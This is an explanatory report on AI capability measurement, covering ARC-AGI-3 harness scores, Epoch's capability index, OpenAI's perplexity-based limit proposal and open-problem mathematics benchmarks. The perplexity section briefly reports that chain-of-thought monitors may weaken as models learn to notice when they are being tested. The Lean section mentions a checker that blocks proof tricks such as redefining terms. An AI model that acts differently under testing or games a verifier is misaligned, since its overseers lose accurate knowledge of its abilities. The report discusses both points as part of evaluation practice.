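As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans solve 100% describes what a group can do. ARC Prize has published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 (42%) ended in a complete win. All ten people who played r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

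The baseline for each level comes from the players who finished it. ARC Prize ranks them by the number of actions they used and takes the middle player, or, if the number of players is even, whichever of the middle two used more actions. On a hard final level, the baseline therefore reflects only the people good enough to finish, which makes it harder to match than a typical tester. But the testers earned money for completing games, not for using fewer actions, so they could probably have used fewer if they had tried.

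At launch, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten players, as The Decoder reported. It then found that luck affected this baseline too much, because an unlucky early choice in at least one level could rule out the shortest route. ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. These changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

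Forum user momom2 objects that the scoring guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything lower, making it close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches the best human. The complaint about human scores is largely fair, because the 100% human score follows from how ARC Prize selected the games and defined the baseline. But the scoring has turned out to be far from yes-or-no, since later models have scored across most of the scale.

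### From 0.5% to 62.7%

These scores come from the semi-private games and the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same simple interface.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure was rescored under the median baseline. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had put frontier AI at 0.26%. The next models made no progress, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A model with such a low score may still have won a level. If it completes only the tutorial of a six-level game and takes twice as many actions as the baseline, it gets 1.2% for that game.

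Some of the difference between Opus 5 and Astra may come from their effort settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time for only one effort level, high, while Astra got its 62.7% at maximum effort. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8%, still a large lead. Developers may mean different amounts of thinking by "high", though, so even this comparison is approximate.

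### What the model remembers between turns

A player learns a game over dozens or hundreds of moves, but a language model does not automatically retain information from one request to the next. The harness has to supply whatever the model needs from the game so far.

With the Standard harness, the model receives a record of earlier moves and the notes it wrote in its replies, but not the private reasoning behind those moves. If it works out what a control does, it must write this down or work it out again on the next turn. In July 2026, OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than about 42 grids would fit, while one level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions.

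Good notes are therefore valuable. Astra developed a compact shorthand for its notes, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some examples. One note records that the player is at certain coordinates, facing west and carrying nothing. Another lists which parts of a mechanism to extend or retract, and in what order. Other models had done something similar, but Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense.

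The Provider Adapter harness instead uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, although ARC Prize cannot read it. When the conversation becomes too long, a process called compaction condenses it, so the model can keep what it learned on earlier levels.

OpenAI had already tried these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol, using the 25 public games. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, which also cut the text it wrote to about a sixth. It thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

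OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. The 38.3% still cannot show that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, because Opus 5's 30.16% came from the semi-private games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which suggests that the public games are easier. The technical report also describes them as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

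### Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. The table gives the scores and the approximate cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
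| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than its best score with the Standard harness. Raising the effort added at most about three points. The 99.9% at high effort is not meaningfully better than the 98.6% at maximum effort, because ARC Prize runs each test only once and each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points.

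With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. This is likely because Astra had to reconstruct its understanding of the game on every turn, and longer reasoning helped it do so.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, a gap of 17.7 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because the gap would be slightly more than twice its standard error even if Astra had scored either 0% or 100% on every game, the noisiest possible case. However, the table contains many differences, and this one stands out because it is surprising, so chance is more plausible than that calculation suggests.

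The gap may come from differences in what the model can remember. With private reasoning off, a model may do more of its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that work privately and then lose it. The Provider Adapter results fit this explanation. That harness preserved Astra's reasoning, and Astra did slightly better at low effort than at none. ARC Prize does not explain the gap, and checking this explanation would require comparing the notes from the two runs.

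Better memory also made the runs cheaper. The Provider Adapter cost less at every effort level, and its runs across the public and semi-private games were about 3.7 times faster in total. On the Standard harness, the maximum-effort run was the cheapest of the six, perhaps because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns. Still, all twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

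### Which score to use

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every model the same interface, so a developer cannot raise a weak model's score by building software around it. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to win with this harness. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it described this set-up as using no harness, and argued that specially built harnesses measure the intelligence of the people who design them.

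ARC Prize concluded that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, based mainly on tests of a harness built at Duke University. The researchers designed the harness using three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0.0% on bp35. These results are less clear than the conclusion suggests, because the harness worked extremely well on tr87 even though the researchers hadn't designed it around either game.

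OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way customers use it. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, and both ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, work this way. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's argument, since a human player remembers why they made their last move.

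The Standard harness is the better basis for ranking models from different developers, but a shared interface does not affect all models equally. When private reasoning disappears, a model that relies on it will lose more than one trained to write detailed notes. The Provider Adapter better shows what people can do with a model in practice, but it can't show how far Astra is ahead of Claude Opus 5 unless ARC Prize tests both models with their developers' own memory features.

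Chollet accepts a version of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He acknowledges that different settings make comparisons less even, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores.

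Many readers nevertheless saw Astra's 99.9% compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was misleading because the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this mistake, which TNW had also made in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

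TNW also found that OpenAI's live announcement gave a score of 99.99%, while an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists almost the same two figures for high and maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to its best run. Choosing the best of six runs makes a score look better than it is, though the difference here is small.

### Near-perfect scores on public games

Several other groups have claimed scores of about 100%, mostly with harnesses that do much more than preserve memory. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. Its harness stores the game history in files that the model can search, and the model can also write programs to analyse the game. Nvidia reported that its harness enabled the same model to clear every level.

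As with the earlier ARC-AGI tests, scores that developers measure themselves almost certainly come from the public set. ARC Prize states this on its community leaderboard for Tycho, a system that scored 100% at a cost of $2,986. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, to show how little a perfect public score can mean.

In Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Google's Gemini Flash scored 37.33% when it started without help and 96.42% when it received notes that GPT-5.6 had made from earlier play. This is good evidence that one model can pass useful knowledge to another. The higher score does not measure learning an unfamiliar game, because Gemini Flash already had information about how the game worked.

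Tools also change what a score measures. ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code or take notes.

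### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do once they understand it. ARC Prize had instead expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to complete the games.

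ARC Prize concludes that Astra has passed human parity on its own measure of action efficiency. The result is strong, but Astra could reason at length before each move without lowering its score, while the human testers had a time limit and no reward for using fewer moves. Astra may need less experience of a game than people do, but the result doesn't show that it needs less time, money or prior training.

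According to TNW, OpenAI relied on the 99.9% score when it announced that the age of AGI had begun. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that even a perfect score would not prove a model was AGI.

This position is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Under that definition, an AGI must learn these games as efficiently as people do, but a model that does so has shown only one of the kinds of skill required. Astra also didn't match human efficiency when it used the Standard harness, and ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to do so with that harness.

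ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games are narrow. They share one format, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and every level has a definite way to win. Real problems often have none of these features. ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

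## Placing models on one scale with composite indices and perplexity

FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI tests each distinguished models for a while, but none of them is useful for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the older model would score about zero on a hard test and the newer one would score near the maximum on an easy one. A composite index addresses this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model. OpenAI has proposed a different common scale, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text and requires no test questions.

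### A chain of overlapping tests

The results below come from data that Epoch AI published with its composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates the American AIME competition. A dash means the data contains no result.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 96.0 | 11% | – | – |
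| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, medium effort (August 2025) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, and running both models on all three tests would do little to help compare them. GPT-5 would get almost everything right on GSM8K, and LLaMA-7B would almost certainly get nothing right on FrontierMath. But GPT-4 has scores on the first two tests and o3-mini has scores on the last two, so a chain of comparisons connects the oldest model to the newest.

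GPT-4 connects the two tests only weakly, because it scored near the top of GSM8K and at the bottom of the competition test. Its scores show that the competition test is much harder, but they are little help in estimating how much harder. The index therefore needs many more tests and models, with a lot of overlap between them. Epoch AI says the index currently uses 41 benchmarks.

### Fitting ability and difficulty together

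Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It applies the logistic curve from psychometrics to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's questions are closer in difficulty, because scores then rise quickly over a narrow range of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the tradeoff with a test-maker who has 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally difficult, the test measures models near that level precisely. Spreading out their difficulty covers more models but measures each one less precisely.

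An invented example with three models and two benchmarks shows how benchmarks can be joined on one scale. The older model was tested only on the easy benchmark, the newer model only on the hard one, and the middle model on both. The figures in brackets are predictions.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | (5%) | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Newer model | (98%) | 73% | 4 |
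| Difficulty of the test | 0 | 3 | |

If both slopes are 1, the formula turns around to give C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)). The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The scale has no natural zero, so let the easy test have a difficulty of 0. The older model scored 50% on it, which gives it a capability of 0.
2. The middle model scored 88% on the same test. ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so its capability is 2.
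3. The middle model scored 27% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty. The difficulty is therefore 3.
4. The newer model scored 73% on the hard test, 1 unit above its difficulty, so its capability is 4.

The older and newer models are 4 units apart, although they never took the same test. This result depends entirely on the middle model. If its developer had trained it on problems like those in the hard test and it had scored 50% instead of 27%, the test's difficulty would be estimated at 2, and the newer model's estimated capability would fall by one unit to 3 even though its own answers were the same.

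The example also had to assume the slopes, because four scores are too few to estimate them along with everything else. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about five scores for each quantity they estimated. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. No set of values fits all the scores exactly, so a computer searches for the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The zero point is WinoGrande, a common-sense test, whose slope the researchers fixed at 1.

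### What the index numbers mean

Epoch AI rescales the fitted scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. A 10-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 a year in their original units (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 index points a year (11 to 16). Later results fit this rate fairly well. The record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 15 points a year.

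An index built from benchmarks could measure something that matters only on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared their index with METR's time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had results on both FrontierMath and METR's tasks, and a close fit is much easier to get with so few. METR's tasks are also a kind of benchmark, so the comparison shows that two collections of tests agree, not that either predicts useful work.

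The record is also long enough to test whether the speed of progress has changed. The best-fitting break in the trend is in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is modest evidence on its own, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But METR's time horizons also appeared to grow faster from 2024, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four.

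### When the hardest tests saturate

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the index "saturation-proof". That is true for models that some harder test can still tell apart. GSM8K is saturated, but this does not affect comparisons between today's models because FrontierMath and other hard tests have replaced it. For the most capable models, a harder test may not exist yet.

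Suppose the hard test in the invented example has 41 problems and a new model solves 40 of them, as Astra did on FrontierMath Tier 4. Its estimated capability is 6.7, but the 95% interval for its true success rate, roughly 87% to 99.9%, corresponds to capabilities from 4.9 to 10.4. A model that solved 20 of the 41 would have a capability interval only about 1.3 units wide. If the new model had solved all 41, its score would set no upper limit on its capability, and any finite estimate would depend on the fitting procedure's penalty for extreme values.

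The uncertainty is also lopsided, since a nearly perfect score rules out low capabilities much better than very high ones. Epoch AI's published intervals for leading models often have this shape. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 and an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends 2.5 points below the score and 4.4 above it. Later data from Epoch AI gives the same model 153.1, with an interval from 151.3 to 155.1. The later interval is just over half as wide, probably because a leading model's score is least certain when it first appears, before results from newer models and tests have fixed the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks more precisely.

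The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the record in April 2026, runs from 159.0 to 164.9. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have recently gained 16.6 points a year, so they would take about four months to improve by the width of that interval. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June with 162.5, but its 0.8-point lead is far too small to show that it was the better model.

Developers' own indices have the same problem. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview, describes an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made its score less certain.

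When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the data can show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are somewhat too high. Errors in the questions also inflate estimated difficulty, because they keep even a perfect model below the 100% that the basic formula assumes. Epoch AI refits everything whenever new results arrive, so a corrected or newly solved benchmark can change the scores of models that nobody has retested.

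### What one number hides

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also gives scores by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, so the general ranking would mislead someone choosing a model to write software.

These subject scores use the same scale as the general index. A mathematics score of 170 means Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. It does not mean Astra is better at mathematics than at programming in any absolute sense, because the scores compare each model with other models. A subject score can be much noisier than the general index because it requires only two benchmarks instead of four. The cybersecurity score includes many benchmarks that the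 general index leaves out, while the mathematics and software scores use only benchmarks already in it.

Differences between subjects tend to follow model families. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general level. An earlier analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. One was close to general capability, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", represented strong coding with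 weak vision and mathematics.

The general score also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new questions. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A different mixture can change the order of the top models. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to its *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*.

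The index is still useful. A single capability number per model explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The index easily distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-5, which are about 24 points apart, but it can't show which of two models released in the same season is better. Whether a general score predicts dangerous capability is a separate question.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

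On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a scale that does not depend on benchmarks. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then make it useful through post-training, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Pachocki argues that new abilities come from the base model and that post-training mostly brings them out, so he wants developers to compare their base models by perplexity.

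To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the base model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and perfect prediction gives 1.

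OpenAI's published figures are logarithms of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, though news reports often call them perplexity. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the figures come from a fixed set of the company's own code that it kept out of training. The table converts them, on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. The last two rows use details from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

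| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain of thought |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but OpenAI expects new ones |

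These small differences apply to every token. A gap of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 adds up to 80 over a 1,000-token passage, which means that GPT-4 gave the whole passage about 10³⁵ times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

Perplexity can distinguish models even when a benchmark is too hard or too easy to do so. GPT-2 would score zero on most modern tests, and GPT-4 nearly saturated many of the old ones, but an evaluator can measure both models' perplexity on the same text. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before the model at 0.76 began solving them in quick succession. A benchmark of those problems would have shown no progress for most of that time, even though perplexity was falling.

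However, perplexity levels were matched with notable achievements only afterwards. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, and says it may not even be testing for the abilities that appear there. A few such matches at one company are suggestive, but they can't establish that the next fall in perplexity will bring another leap in ability.

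### The proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up.

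The proposal specifies neither a first limit nor a date. It also leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural quantity to limit.

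A limit on perplexity has a practical advantage over one based on benchmarks, because developers can measure perplexity on the base model, before post-training and release. It may also work better than a limit on computing power, which would gradually loosen as better training methods let developers reach the same perplexity with less computing.

### Why the values are hard to compare

Two equally good models can have different perplexities if their tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose both models give a 1,000-character text the same probability, e⁻²⁰⁰. If one tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is more than twice the published gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this part of the problem, since both models then get 0.20.

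Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o introduced another. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, an uncorrected graph would understate the progress after GPT-4.

The choice of text also affects the results, because a developer that trains heavily on code will do well on a test made of code. Toby Ord has objected that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. He also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Outsiders cannot check, because publishing the company's code would let other developers train on it. A shared private text held by an independent body would help,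 though someone would have to keep replacing it as code and writing changed.

Nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach, either. Some of any text is unpredictable, and as models approach that floor, smaller improvements will represent larger advances. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.30, it removes only a fifth. Equal steps in log-perplexity therefore may not be equal steps in ability, which makes it hard to choose a limit in advance.

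Low perplexity does not guarantee correct predictions. Ten months before OpenAI's proposal, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) argued mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity may be unsuitable for choosing between models. For example, on a series of choices between two tokens, one model might always give the right token a probability of 60%, so that its first choice is always correct and its log-perplexity is 0.51. Another might give the right token 99% nine times out of ten but only 10% the tenth time. The second model makes more mistakes, yet it has the better (lower) log-perplexity, 0.24. This is a good reason not to choose between two similar models by perplexity alone, but it matters less for Pachocki's purpose, which is to follow large changes over several years.

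### Progress at fixed perplexity

Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges this, according to Mint's *Explained*, and gives chain-of-thought reasoning as the main example. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its base model's perplexity.

The omission can be large, as OpenAI's models show. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are close together on the graph. On Epoch AI's index they are about 26 points apart, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If the graph is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, and a limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have prevented very little of it. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026.

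Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect across developers. Outsiders can measure the perplexity of open-weight models because their developers let anyone download them. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured their base models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all of it from after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula of this form:

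ECI = constant + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The number c measures how much newer models gain over older ones whose base models predict text equally well. It is estimated at 6.9 index points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight reasoning models gained over the same period, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The choice of text barely changed the result, which weakens Ord's objection about code, at least for these models.

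If the same were true of the leading developers, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov does not consider this a decisive argument against a limit, because slowing progress that much may still be worthwhile. He is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models. OpenAI's record gives some reason for doubt, because far more than 52% of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came at nearly constant perplexity.

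The estimate has other weaknesses. It uses only nineteen models, and Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than others do. If newer models are more heavily tuned, some of the 6.9 points reflect higher test scores without a matching gain in ability, though the same tuning would also inflate the 13.3. More importantly, none of these developers was working under a limit. With pretraining frozen, they would probably put more money and effort into post-training, which could raise the rate. They might also exhaust what post-training can draw from the same base model, which would lower it.

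A limit on perplexity would give developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, whereas benchmarks give them a reason to make their models look better. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing it. Its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it, but it could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice a missing letter at once, but might not notice that a base model was slightly worse than it could have been at predicting one kind of code.

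## Unsolved mathematics as a test

An open problem is a mathematical question that nobody has answered. In 2026, evaluators began to build benchmarks from open problems because the best models had reached the top of the hardest tests with known answers. Even a composite index can't measure those models precisely unless it includes tests they often fail. The new benchmarks soon showed that AI can solve problems that interest mathematicians. However, these benchmarks are much less useful for ranking models, since most models still score zero.

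### What evaluators gain and lose

Open problems largely remove the risk of contamination, because their answers aren't yet known and so can't leak. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add that success on open problems directly measures whether AI can advance a field of research, which is what people ultimately want to know.

The supply of problems is also large. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online catalogue of problems posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős. According to Burnham, it lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 are still unsolved.

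However, nobody knows how hard an open problem is. It may have stayed open for decades because everyone who tried it failed, or because hardly anyone tried. Many of the first Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Even a famous problem can be easier than it looks. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, says how many links a network needs before it must contain every tree of a given size. When GPT-6 Astra proved it in 2026, the proof was surprisingly short.

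Some open problems may have no solution of the kind the test asks for, in which case every model will fail, however good it is. Checking submissions also takes a lot of work because there is no stored answer to compare them with. The First Proof project, which asks for proofs in ordinary mathematical language, needed thirty expert referees to review 39 submissions in its second round. It would have to repeat that work for every new system.

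### Answers that a program can check

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems avoids human refereeing by using problems whose solution is a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to check. An old example from number theory is the counterexample to Leonhard Euler's conjecture that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. The conjecture stood for almost two centuries, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

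The benchmark has 50 problems from working mathematicians, each with its own checking program, or verifier. It still relies on experts to judge which problems matter. Bloom, who helped choose them, expected every mathematician to find some of the choices baffling. An AI system solved one of the problems for the first time in March 2026.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems don't fit this format because they require a proof of a general statement. An answer may also pass the check without being proved, since the benchmark allows verifiers that give only strong numerical evidence. HorizonMath, a similar benchmark with 101 problems, accepts some formulas if their value matches a very precise reference number, so it needs a language model to reject entries that just copy that number.

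Verifiers can also be faulty. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. Out of 50 problems, that leaves 30 to 45 that a model could solve. A model that solved 30 might have solved all of the solvable problems or only two-thirds of them, so evaluators could have trouble telling when the benchmark had saturated.

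### Proofs that a computer can check

FrontierMath Erdős requires a complete proof written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small part of the software, checks every step against basic logical axioms. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

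Lean's kernel checks the proof but not whether the statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, a model can give a valid proof of a different theorem. Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the benchmark's 68 statements. AI translated the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, though Burnham accepts that errors may remain.

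Bloom chose interesting and apparently difficult problems, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. A model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so the task is fair even if the conjecture is false. It would be unfair only if the conjecture could be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run code and search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access. A separate program, Comparator, receives only the model's proof. It checks that the proof establishes exactly the original statement and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, then rechecks every step with the kernel. These checks block tricks such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

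Writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's standard library. A model could find a correct argument and still score zero, so the benchmark may substantially understate mathematical ability.

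### What the first models solved

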